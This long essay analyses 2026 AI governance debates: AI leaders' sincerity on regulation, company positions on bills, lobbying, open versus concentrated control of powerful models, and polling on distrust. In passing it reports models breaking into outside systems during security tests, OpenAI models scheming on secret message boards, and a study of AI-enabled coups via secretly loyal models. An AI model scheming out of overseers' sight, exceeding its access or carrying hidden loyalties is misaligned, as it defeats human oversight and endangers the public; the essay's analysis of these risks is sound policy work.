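Huamani and Chan note that any of these companies could, in theory, slow down whenever it liked. Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to do so without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season stunt.

His test is too simple. Even a sincere leader might keep racing while asking for a rule if he feared less careful rivals, much as a factory owner who wants clean rivers might support a ban on dumping but keep dumping while his competitors do. An insincere leader might do the same because he expected the rule to protect his position, or because he wanted to seem responsible and expected no rule to come. A call for collective action is therefore very weak evidence of sincerity.

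Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and that democracies could slow down only by as much as their companies' lead over China's. If he is right, a coordinated slowdown might delay Anthropic's revenue but wouldn't make it lose its competitive position. That gives rivals a good reason to accept the plan, but it also means we can infer little about anyone's motives from their support for it.

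Partial steps are better evidence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had recently pushed back its release schedule for frontier models and delayed its next model's pre-training (the long first stage of training) by six weeks. VandeHei and Allen connect this to reports that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI thought their most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely. Six weeks is a meaningful delay when companies release new models every few months. But outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would have needed some of that time anyway, and the delay is much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk.

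The companies may also have wanted to avoid a law they would like less. Berkowitz suggests putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown "that's not on its terms". The midterm elections were 51 days away, members of Congress were demanding action, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal. Experts quoted in PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) thought the two companies were seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules.

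Some of the proposals would give the industry a large role in supervising itself. Earlier in 2026, Hassabis proposed a standards body for frontier AI modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which uses brokerage firms' money to police them under a government agency's supervision. He said the body would probably need industry money to pay for talented staff and large-scale testing. Musk wanted competitors to spend a week or two testing each other's models, since few officials understand the technology and rivals have a reason to find faults. Both ideas address a shortage of expertise in government but would leave companies with some control over their supervisors.

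### Reasons to believe the warnings

Several of these leaders warned about AI before they could profit much from doing so. In 2016, while working at Google, Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on how AI systems might cause accidents by pursuing badly specified goals. One of its main examples was a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because nobody told it not to. Altman wrote in early 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Musk was calling AI an existential threat by 2014.

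These early statements are strong evidence against the theory that the leaders invented the danger to sell shares in 2026. They are weaker evidence about the leaders' motives for the rules they now propose, because someone who has believed for a decade that AI is dangerous can still prefer, perhaps without noticing, the solution that suits their company.

Many people with no stake in the companies share the concern. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher at the University of Montreal, signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause, which neither Amodei nor Altman signed. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers that year, and the median respondent put the chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5%. Other researchers, such as Yann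 LeCun, think such fears are greatly exaggerated.

The July petition also won over a critic, Tyler Johnston, who has little reason to do OpenAI a favour. The company subpoenaed the watchdog group he runs, the Midas Project, in 2025 during its legal fight with Musk. Johnston told Nolan that such strong agreement among rivals was "a warning that we really ought to pay attention to".

The investor Gavin Baker thought Amodei was sincere in his proposals and that they were also good for Amodei's business. People on both sides of the question of sincerity tend to neglect the possibility that such a proposal is also right. Fire-safety companies profit from laws that require sprinklers, for example, but sprinklers still put out fires. Baker opposed the proposals because he did not want "a few humans in control of intelligence", an objection that would apply even if Amodei's motives were entirely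 good.

### How the companies treated actual bills

Companies risk almost nothing by supporting regulation in general, but supporting a bill that might pass next month can be expensive. The table lists what companies did about five measures that would have affected them.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Asked for changes, then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs | Opposed | Google and Meta opposed; Musk supported |
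| Ten-year federal ban on state AI laws (defeated in 2025) | Opposed | Had asked for relief from state laws | Lobbyists for Google and Meta pushed for it |
| California's SB 53 (signed in 2025) | Endorsed | Asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead | Technology trade groups opposed |
| New York's RAISE Act (signed in 2025) | Criticised its breadth, then supported the final version | Supported the final version | A committee funded by AI investors campaigned against its sponsor |
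| Illinois' SB 3444 (proposed in 2026) | Opposed | Supported | |

California's SB 1047 was the hardest test of whether AI leaders were sincere. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, submit to outside audits and be able to shut their models down. It would also have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. Altman had asked the Senate in 2023 for an agency that would license powerful models, yet in August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government and that the bill would drive talent out of the state. A national law has advantages over fifty state laws, but no comparable federal bill was close to passing, so in practice OpenAI was choosing no law over this one. In May 2025 Altman told the Senate that a European-style system of prior approval would be "disastrous".

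Anthropic's record is better but mixed. It asked California's legislators to weaken SB 1047, in particular the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. After they made many of the changes it wanted, Amodei wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he did not endorse it. Two years later he proposed letting the federal government block training and releases, the kind of power to act before harm that Anthropic had resisted. The growing danger of the models could explain the change. But California's bill was close to becoming law, while the new proposal faced a hostile White House, so he could ask for more at less risk to his business.

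Anthropic supported SB 53 more straightforwardly, but it gave up less by doing so. The law requires large developers to publish their safety policies, which Anthropic already did, and to report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so they bind Anthropic but not most start-ups. Stigler's theory would predict the opposite. New York's RAISE Act was tougher when the legislature passed it, but the governor negotiated the maximum fine for a first violation down from $10 million to $1 million, and Anthropic and OpenAI supported the weaker version.

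OpenAI's support for the Illinois bill is harder to reconcile with its warnings. The bill would have protected frontier developers from liability for disasters, including ones that killed a hundred people, if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A company might reasonably fear ruinous lawsuits over harms it could not have foreseen, but one that expects its products to become very dangerous is asking a lot if it wants the victims to bear the losses. Huamani reports that in September 2026 OpenAI said it was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements and would keep supporting some state laws, so its position may have changed.

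Google, Meta and xAI have also been inconsistent about regulation or openly opposed to it. In 2025, Google signed the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, while Meta refused to. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and at the end of that year it sued California over a law requiring developers to disclose information about their training data. Meta's resistance matches what Zuckerberg says, so it gives little reason to call him insincere about regulation.

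### Where the money went

The newer AI companies spend very little on federal lobbying. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each spent about $3 million, compared with Meta's $26 million, which covered many subjects besides AI. These totals don't show whether the companies lobbied for or against particular rules.

Election spending is more revealing because political committees choose sides. Leading the Future, a committee that favours light national rules in place of state laws, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Much of it came from Andreessen's firm and from Brockman and his wife, who gave $25 million. The committee's first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta prepared to spend $65 million on state elections in 2026 to support candidates friendly to the AI industry. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public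 First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards and opposes removing state laws unless strong federal ones replace them.

Brockman's donations were his own, not OpenAI's. Still, in November 2026 he signed a call for binding limits on superintelligence, after helping to fund a campaign against a legislator who had written a much milder law. He might say he wanted national rules all along, and he could show it by giving similar sums to candidates who would vote for the limits he now supports.

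Anthropic's donation matched its public position, but it was a small sacrifice. On the day it announced the donation, it also announced raising $30 billion from investors, 1,500 times as much. Political hostility may have harmed it more. In October 2025 Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". A company that cared only about profit would probably have avoided a quarrel with an administration that could restrict its products, unless it thought a reputation for principle was worth more.

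### When distrust defeats the proposal

Critics soon used suspicion of the companies as an argument against their plan. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a handful of powerful laboratories in one country would set the standards and the maximum pace of development for everyone. He particularly disliked exempting them from antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce. A joint slowdown could be such an agreement, so the companies might need the exemption to slow down for safety, but a cartel would ask for the same exemption. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed careful pacing but said a few entities must not control it.

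The distrust extended to the people who would check the companies. Anthropic had suggested METR as a possible evaluator, but Olson reports that sceptics in the industry thought Anthropic's competitors would not accept METR because of its financial and personal ties to Anthropic. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told Huamani and Chan that, until the companies' commitments were firm and public, such audits would be "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled".

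Some of the critics also had money at stake. Cohere competes with the companies whose plan Gomez attacked, Gurley made his career investing in start-ups, and Nvidia would sell fewer chips if development slowed. Nearly everyone in this debate has a financial interest, so having one shouldn't be enough to dismiss an argument. It is a good reason to doubt claims that outsiders can't check, such as how fast an unreleased model is improving. It matters much less when judging a proposed law, because anyone can read the text and work out who it would apply to.

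Besides distrust, the plan faced a Trump administration that favoured light regulation, feared losing ground to China, and might have rejected the same proposal from a university. But the charge of regulatory capture gave opponents a reason that sounded like concern for the public. When Amodei called for regulation again on November 30, Sacks repeated the charge. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

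According to VandeHei and Allen, there were no new laws and no real enforcement by early December. The main result of the September campaign was a voluntary accord, signed at the White House on September 29, in which the companies promised to police themselves. The accord requires more trust in the companies than almost any of the laws they had proposed, because no outsider can make them keep the promise.

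## Should control of the most powerful AI stay with a few actors?

Opponents of the September plan to slow AI development objected that it would leave a handful of companies in charge. The obvious alternative is to make the most capable models widely available, for example by releasing their weights, but many people who fear AI think this would give a weapon to anyone who wanted one. The disagreement intensified in July 2026. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models broke into outside systems during security tests, and Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone could download, had matched the best American models. Between July 24 and July 28, Jensen Huang, Dario Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg each took a public position on who should have such models.

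### The case for few holders

The case for keeping control with a few actors has four premises: some AI capabilities could kill a great many people, nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public, one careless or malicious holder is enough to cause a disaster, and competition makes holders less careful.

Biology is probably the most worrying example of a dangerous capability. In his July statement for Anthropic, Amodei worried that a capable model might help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus. Defending against it would take years even if a government hurried, as the United States did with COVID-19 vaccines. Zuckerberg is less worried. He points out in Meta's August essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, that people have been able to synthesise harmful compounds for decades but have rarely caused major harm with them, perhaps because there is less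 money in it than in cyberattacks.

Few people want to kill strangers, but past attackers have also lacked skill. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax from a Tokyo rooftop and infected nobody, because it had grown a harmless vaccine strain. Two years later it killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway with the nerve gas sarin. A competent adviser could have told the cult what was wrong with its anthrax. If AI can give that advice, the small number of past attacks is only limited reassurance.

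Both sides agree that released weights are permanent. Twenty-five companies and other organisations conceded in Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the open letter that Huang promoted on July 24, that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified versions are hard to trace. When Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in the summer of 2026, customers lost access to them, but Kimi K3's developer could not do the same because the copies are on other people's computers. Users can also retrain a downloaded model to stop refusing dangerous requests. But a thief who steals a closed model's weights has an equally permanent copy, so permanence is a reason for better security at AI companies as well as for fewer releases.

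Well-meaning developers can still release a dangerous model by mistake. Suppose ten laboratories each have a model that can design viruses, and each tries in good faith to judge whether its model is safe to release. If each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it is, and their errors are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them will release its model. When any member of a group can act alone, the outcome for everyone depends on the most optimistic member. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse.

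Zuckerberg's essay is good evidence that competition weakens caution, although he argues for wide access. He writes that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable" and that delaying American releases by a month could add significant risk to the country's leadership in AI. A company that believes this will find it hard to spend an extra month on safety tests.

However, two competitors are enough for a race, as the United States and the Soviet Union showed with nuclear weapons. The premise about competition therefore supports a single holder, or an agreement between several, more than it supports a few holders. Trying to become the only holder is dangerous too. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that a state that seemed close to dominating the world with AI would prompt its rivals to sabotage its projects. They think this threat could deter everyone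 from trying, as the threat of retaliation deters nuclear attack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sees some promise in this, because both sides would slow down. But if AI projects became very hard to hack, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile strikes and would be dangerously unstable.

### Who wants restrictions, and of what kind?

Ilya Sutskever's 2016 email about sharing less science was part of an exchange that Demis Hassabis started. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces the exchange. Hassabis warned Elon Musk that open-sourcing AI was no cure-all and might be very dangerous, and sent him a blog post on the subject. Musk forwarded the email to his colleagues at OpenAI.

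Sutskever's reply summarised the post's argument. If AI might suddenly improve itself far beyond human ability, and if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware to build unsafe AI. He therefore thought OpenAI should eventually share less of its science, though everyone should still benefit from the result. Hassabis had a competitive reason to discourage openness, since his laboratory was ahead and OpenAI was using its openness to recruit researchers, but his warning could still have been correct.

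In September 2017, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman objected to any arrangement that would let Elon Musk make himself a dictator, according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. They were negotiating with Musk over control of OpenAI, so they also had something to gain from limiting his power.

Hendrycks and colleagues borrow nonproliferation from nuclear policy. They want to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors by tracking advanced chips, much as governments track uranium, and by protecting model weights from theft. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy*, nonproliferation is one of three parts of their plan, alongside deterrence and competitiveness. They therefore expect several powerful countries to have advanced AI. Alexandr Wang, one of the plan's three co-authors, was running Scale AI at the time, which sold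 training data to leading AI developers. He joined Meta in 2025 to lead its superintelligence work.

Amodei's position is narrower than his critics often suggest. In July 2026, American officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, and some people accused Anthropic of wanting such a ban to protect its business. Amodei rejected the idea of a ban, saying that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He also said a ban would do little against terrorists and hackers, who are unlikely to be operating as legitimate American businesses.

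His greatest fear is also about concentrated power. He thinks an authoritarian government might build better models than the United States and use them for permanent military superiority or extreme repression of its own people. To prevent this, he wants to keep advanced chips from China and stop large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. To reduce misuse, he wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Developers could still release the weights of a powerful model that passed.

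AI companies also restrict some strong models to a few users. In April 2026, Anthropic limited its Mythos model to selected companies and software maintainers so that they could fix security flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. This gives defenders a head start, but it leaves Anthropic to decide who gets access.

That discretion worries Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. He describes how Anthropic changed a model's behaviour without telling users and reversed course after researchers criticised it. He objects less to the decision than to Anthropic's assumption that it was entitled to make it, and writes that "good intentions are not a governance system". His objection therefore does not depend on whether Anthropic's leaders are sincere. He co-founded Perplexity, an AI company that signed the letter Huang promoted.

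Companies can also restrict a model unnecessarily. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) calls OpenAI's nervousness about releasing GPT-2 in 2019 a "misplaced worry". OpenAI could easily correct that mistake by releasing the weights nine months later, but nobody can withdraw a dangerous model after releasing it. This is a good reason to wait with any single model. But if companies wait every time, they might accumulate years of exclusive access to the strongest AI, which could also become hard to reverse.

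### What a few holders could do

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe the main danger of leaving powerful AI with a few people. Today, anyone who tries to seize a country needs many others to cooperate. In August 1991, hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. A leader whose AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials would not need to worry about them refusing.

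Davidson and colleagues identify three ways AI could enable a coup. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only him. A developer could secretly make its models loyal to its chief executive, then sell them to a government that uses them throughout its armed forces. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, weapons design and strategy. To prevent this, they want rules against AI systems helping with coups, audits that look for secret loyalties, and access to the strongest capabilities for several independent groups, which doesn't require giving the models to everyone.

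Writing for himself on an OpenAI blog, Ball (2026) argues in *Introducing Intelligence Age* that rulers have always depended on people to fight for them and pay taxes. If machines can fight and data centres can produce the wealth that governments tax, rulers will have much less reason to bargain with the public. Elections could continue as usual while voters lost most of their influence. But Ball also rejects the most radical decentralisation, because a world in which any malicious person can easily harm millions is not free in any useful sense.

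Altman has argued against concentrated power more often than most of his rivals. In April 2026, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his home, he published a blog post comparing the struggle over AGI to the "ring of power" in J. R. R. Tolkien's novels. According to The Decoder's *Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home*, his solution was to share the technology widely and "for no one to have the ring". He wanted to do this by giving individuals more power and keeping democratic institutions in control. He was also proud of refusing to give Musk sole control of OpenAI, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*.

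A chief executive behaves well partly because customers, employees, courts and journalists can punish him if he doesn't. If he became powerful enough to ignore them, and his staff stopped bringing him bad news, his conduct might get worse even if he had sincerely meant to use that power for good. Evidence that a leader has good motives today is therefore a weak reason to give him power that nobody can later take away.

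In *Our principles*, published on April 26, Altman wrote that either a handful of companies would control superintelligence or people would hold power in a decentralised way, and that the second was much better. Altman and Pachocki added in June that spreading power would be safer, because concentrated power makes societies fragile. Neither document commits OpenAI to releasing the weights of its best models. Altman also allowed for restrictions in *Our principles*, where he wrote that OpenAI might sometimes have to trade some of people's empowerment for a more resilient society.

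OpenAI has used the same theme against its main competitor, Anthropic. In a staff memo in the spring of 2026, OpenAI's revenue chief, Denise Dresser, accused Anthropic of building its message on fear, restriction and "the idea that a small group of elites should control AI". Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* reports that in the same memo she praised demand for OpenAI's products on Amazon's cloud and accused Anthropic of inflating its revenue. Her job was to win business customers from companies like Anthropic, so the memo was hardly meant to describe Anthropic's views fairly.

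Her description fits Anthropic's limited release of Mythos better than it fits Amodei's proposals for regulation. In January he named AI companies among the groups that might use powerful AI to seize control. In June he argued that the government should be able to block dangerous AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). That would give Anthropic's leaders less control over their models.

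### Do defenders need the same models?

The letter that Huang promoted makes a different argument for wide access. If attackers have advanced AI, the people defending a bank or a power station need comparable models to find weaknesses first. Relying on a few closed models is also risky, because thieves can steal them and outsiders may not notice when they fail. If every hospital used one company's model, a single flaw could affect them all. With open weights, many researchers can look for problems and fix them.

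Zuckerberg argues that safety depends on a balance of power. In a July 28 newspaper article, covered in the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026), he rejected the idea that a small group of experts should decide what is best for society. In his August essay, he argues that one person with a superintelligent lawyer could win in court even when they were wrong, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is now. Similarly, one person with superhuman hacking skills could break into almost anything, but if everyone had those skills, people would use them to secure their own systems.

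The courtroom example works because both sides argue the same case before a judge, and a better lawyer on one side can answer a better lawyer on the other. Attackers and defenders are less evenly matched in computer security. Defenders can search their own software for flaws before releasing it, but a small hospital may take months to install a security update that an attacker can study in minutes. In biology, everyone could have access to an expert virologist and still lack a vaccine.

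Zuckerberg offers two better reasons to expect defenders to win. The first is that defenders will usually have more computing power, so they can get more out of the same model. The second is that Hugging Face used widely available open models to patch its vulnerabilities during a recent security incident. Open models did help a defender in that case, but a technology company has far more expertise than most possible victims.

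Zuckerberg's plan for biology is weaker. He says society should adjust its strategy if harmful examples begin to appear. But no one can recall weights after their release, and the first harmful example might be a pandemic. He also wants tighter control of dangerous physical materials and faster approval of new treatments. Both measures would help whatever companies do with their models. Amodei doesn't claim to know that attackers will have the advantage. He wants rigorous tests of each model before release to find out.

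Spreading models widely may also do little to keep people in control of AI. Platformer objects that Zuckerberg treats safety as a question of who has power, at a time when OpenAI's models had spent months scheming on secret message boards. In his essay, Zuckerberg expects billions of AI agents with different goals to check one another, but he admits that one self-improving system might still become more capable than all the others combined. To prevent this, he wants frontier companies to devote most of their computing power to people's own goals. The public would then have to trust a few companies to do so.

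Some critics reject both sides' plans. Fortune (2026) quotes Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against dangerous AI. He wants governments to arrange a pause in advanced AI development, so that nobody would have the next generation of models for now.

### What the speakers would gain

All of these business leaders favour policies that would help their own companies. Nvidia sells chips, so it benefits when thousands of organisations run their own models, and it would lose sales under the export controls Amodei wants. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, which brought in $59.36 billion in a single quarter. PPC Land counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in Zuckerberg's August essay and none of "advertising". Free models don't threaten Meta's advertising income, as Zuckerberg acknowledged in 2024, and could take customers from competitors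 that charge for theirs.

Anthropic sells access to closed models and has never released open weights, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). Chip controls and limits on distillation would hold back Chinese developers whose models are cheaper. The ban that Amodei rejected would have helped Anthropic too, so his rejection is some evidence against the simplest cynical explanation. The evidence is not strong, because supporting the ban would have confirmed his critics' claims.

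Most of the 25 original signatories of the open-weights letter had something to gain from open models. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* says none of them sold access to a closed frontier model, which overlooks Microsoft, whose cloud customers could buy OpenAI's. Google and OpenAI later joined, although both sell closed models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that OpenAI had also been warning policymakers about powerful open weights. The signatories promised no particular releases, so a company could easily sign the letter while arguing against open models elsewhere.

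As with the calls for regulation, these interests are reasons to check the arguments, but they don't refute them. Anthropic benefits when people worry about open weights, but anyone can confirm that a company can't delete weights that other people have downloaded. Outsiders have much more trouble checking a claim that an unreleased model is too dangerous to share.

When speakers admit something that weakens their own position, the admission deserves more trust than their other claims. Nvidia and its co-signatories admit that nobody can recall open weights once they are released. Amodei agrees with them that open weights strengthen competition and give customers more control. Zuckerberg admits that one self-improving system might overpower the rest.

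Even if every business leader told the truth, the public would probably hear a biased selection of it. Huang has little reason to dwell on pandemics, Amodei has little reason to dwell on Anthropic's power to choose its users, and Zuckerberg left advertising out of his essay. To judge the whole argument, readers also need to ask what each of them left out.

### An example with numbers

A simple calculation with invented numbers can show how reducing one of the two dangers increases the other. Suppose each holder of a very powerful model has a 2% chance of causing a disaster, by accident or by letting the wrong person use it. Each also has a 10% chance of wanting to abuse the model to seize power, but an attempt succeeds only if every holder joins in, because any honest holder would stop it. Assume for now that each holder's behaviour is independent of the others'.

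If each of n holders has a 2% chance (p) of causing a disaster and a 10% chance (q) of abusing its power, the total risk is roughly 1 − (1 − p)^n + q^n. The part before the plus sign is the chance that at least one holder causes a disaster, which grows with every new holder. The last term is the chance that all of them abuse their power, which shrinks quickly as holders are added. The sum double-counts the rare cases where both happen, but this makes little difference here.

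With one holder, the total risk is 12%, mostly from abuse. A second holder reduces it to 5%, because abuse would require both to be corrupt. With three holders the risk rises slightly to 6%, and with fifty it is 64%, almost all of it from disasters. On these assumptions, a few holders are safer than either a monopoly or wide release.

But the holders' motives may not be independent. AI companies recruit from one another, share investors and answer to the same governments, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Suppose there is a 50% chance that all the holders share the same motives, so either all or none would abuse their power. Otherwise, their motives are independent as before. The table also shows the results if they always share the same motives.

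| Number of holders | Risk if motives are independent | Risk if there is a 50% chance of shared motives | Risk if motives are always shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| 2 | 5% | 9% | 14% |
| 3 | 6% | 11% | 16% |
| 50 | 64% | 69% | 74% |

If holders always share the same motives, adding a second does not protect against abuse and adds another chance of disaster, so one holder is safest. In this example, two holders are safer than one only if the chance that they share motives is below about 78%. Three companies run by former colleagues may therefore protect the public less than two organisations with different interests, such as a company and a public laboratory.

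The result also depends on whether an honest holder could stop a corrupt one. If one company were far enough ahead to seize power alone, each additional holder would be another possible tyrant. With two holders, the chance that at least one abuses its power would be 19%, and the total risk would be about 23%. Davidson and colleagues' advice to share the strongest capabilities makes sense only if the recipients can stop one another.

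Competition could also undo much of the benefit. If a race raised each holder's chance of causing a disaster from 2% to 5%, the total risk with two independent holders would be 11%, only slightly lower than with one holder who wasn't racing. With three, it would be 14%, higher than with that single holder.

Huang and Zuckerberg could reply that wide access gives defenders better tools and so makes each attack less likely to succeed. That would help, but for fifty holders to be as safe as two, each one's chance of causing a disaster would have to fall from 2% to about 0.1%. Open weights could have far more than fifty holders. If a million people download a model and each has a one-in-ten-million chance of causing a disaster with it, the total risk is still about 10%.

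The calculation gives a disaster and a seizure of power equal weight, but people may reasonably disagree with that. Someone who thinks a permanent dictatorship would be worse than a terrible but temporary disaster should accept a higher risk of disaster to avoid dictatorship, and so might prefer more holders. Someone who thinks the disaster might be human extinction would probably prefer fewer.

### Few developers, few users or few deciders?

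Control of AI can mean developing a model, using it or deciding what others may do with it. Different groups can do each of these. Boeing and Airbus build most of the world's large airliners, but billions of passengers use them, and public regulators, not the manufacturers, have the final say on whether a new design is safe enough to carry people.

Giving everyone a personal AGI, as OpenAI promises, would create many users. But if OpenAI runs the model on its own computers, it can change the model's behaviour, raise the price or close an account without the user's consent. Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg’s AI Future* similarly objects to Meta's plans that access to a large platform's agent is different from personal control over AI.

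Open weights give users more control, because they can alter a model and keep running it after its developer loses interest. Meta offered some of this control in August, when it opened the weights of Muse Glimmer and said it would soon do the same for a version of Muse Spark 1.2, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). But few people can train such a model from scratch. Scott (2026), writing in ScheerPost, notes that Nvidia still leads the market for advanced AI chips and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google lead in cloud computing. Millions of people may therefore use open-weight models while a few companies control the chips and cloud computing needed to run the largest ones.

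The two sides also disagree about who should decide. Zuckerberg says that no one, including him, should make decisions about superintelligence alone, and he has given Meta's independent directors the power to approve safety criteria and review each release against them. This is a real check on day-to-day decisions, but he controls a majority of Meta's shareholder votes and can replace the directors. Amodei wants the government to have power over releases. Altman wrote in *Our principles* that AI laboratories should not make the key decisions alone, and in August he worried that people frightened by AI would give up too much liberty for safety. Hassabis has proposed an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight.

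The four premises bear more on who should use and develop powerful AI than on who should control access to it. The dangers of biological misuse, releases that can't be undone and careless holders are reasons to limit who can use the most dangerous models. The danger of a race between developers is a reason to have fewer of them, or an agreement between them. None of the premises implies that the same few people should decide who gets access, and the danger of a coup is a strong reason they should not.

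Only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, are authorised to keep live smallpox virus, but they don't decide alone what happens to it. The World Health Organization inspects them and oversees their research, and its member states debate whether to destroy the remaining stocks. This arrangement is easier for smallpox than for AI because owning the virus brings in little money. A company with the strongest AI model can sell access to millions of people, so it has much more to lose by letting others decide who may use it.

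## Does distrust of AI companies make people support regulation?

Regulation is the usual way to let someone other than AI companies decide about powerful AI, and most Americans say they want it. Most also distrust the companies, but distrust seems to make people hardly more likely to want regulation in general, which many people who trust the companies want too. People who trust the companies less are more likely to want AI development slowed down.

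### Why distrust might lead to regulation

The best-known theory comes from the economists Philippe Aghion, Yann Algan, Pierre Cahuc and Andrei Shleifer. In *Regulation and Distrust* (2010), they found that countries where people trust each other less tend to regulate business more heavily. They argue that this happens because people who expect a factory owner to poison the river will vote for rules to stop him, even if they think the inspectors take bribes. To these voters, badly enforced rules still seem better than none.

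*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 American adults from late September. Only 31% approved of how President Trump was dealing with AI, and 39% trusted neither party to handle it well. Yet about eight in ten thought keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government.

Hans Pitlik and Ludek Kouba argued in 2015 that people prefer state rules when they trust the state more than big firms. Someone who thinks officials and executives are equally dishonest has less reason to put officials in charge.

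Aghion and his colleagues mostly studied whether people trust others in general, rather than whether they trust a particular industry. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) cite closer parallels, such as a study in which people who trusted the fuel industry were less supportive of rules on petrol supply. Bullock and his colleagues expected to find the same pattern for AI.

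### How many people want regulation

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 86% of adults supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. When given four options for what American AI companies should do, 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down.

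Other pollsters have found similar majorities. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, Americans wanted to slow AI development that month but not stop it. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten voters in a Fox News poll preferred careful development, while two in ten preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. In a Gallup survey earlier that year, 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly.

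Polls by groups that campaign for stronger safeguards get similar results. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), nearly three quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), voters chose mandatory safety and security standards over every alternative offered. Fox News and Quinnipiac found similar support, so the sponsors' views probably don't explain these majorities.

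Support for regulation looks more modest when surveys make people choose priorities. In Anthropic's survey, 71% of Americans wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, but a majority wanted it to have more than a minimal role in only two of eight areas, privacy (56%) and child safety (52%). When respondents picked the three measures that would do most to make AI benefit humanity, 47% chose holding companies legally liable for harm, 44% chose putting safety before growth, and 27% chose slowing development for safety. Many people who would accept slower AI apparently care more about other measures.

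Support for safety standards is too broad to depend entirely on distrust. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 24% of respondents had at least some trust in AI leaders and 86% supported the standards. At least 10% of respondents must therefore be in both groups, which is about two fifths of those who trusted the leaders, and the true share could be much higher. We can't tell from the published totals whether distrustful people were any more supportive, so we need studies that compare individuals.

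### Two studies that seem to disagree

Bullock and colleagues used a survey of 1,099 American adults from mid-2023. They measured support for slowing AI development, for example through regulation or public campaigns, and for banning certain kinds of advanced AI, such as AI smarter than humans. They measured trust in AI companies with three questions, including whether the creators of large language models put safety over profits. That question is close to one about motives, but they averaged the three answers, so we can't tell how much it mattered by itself.

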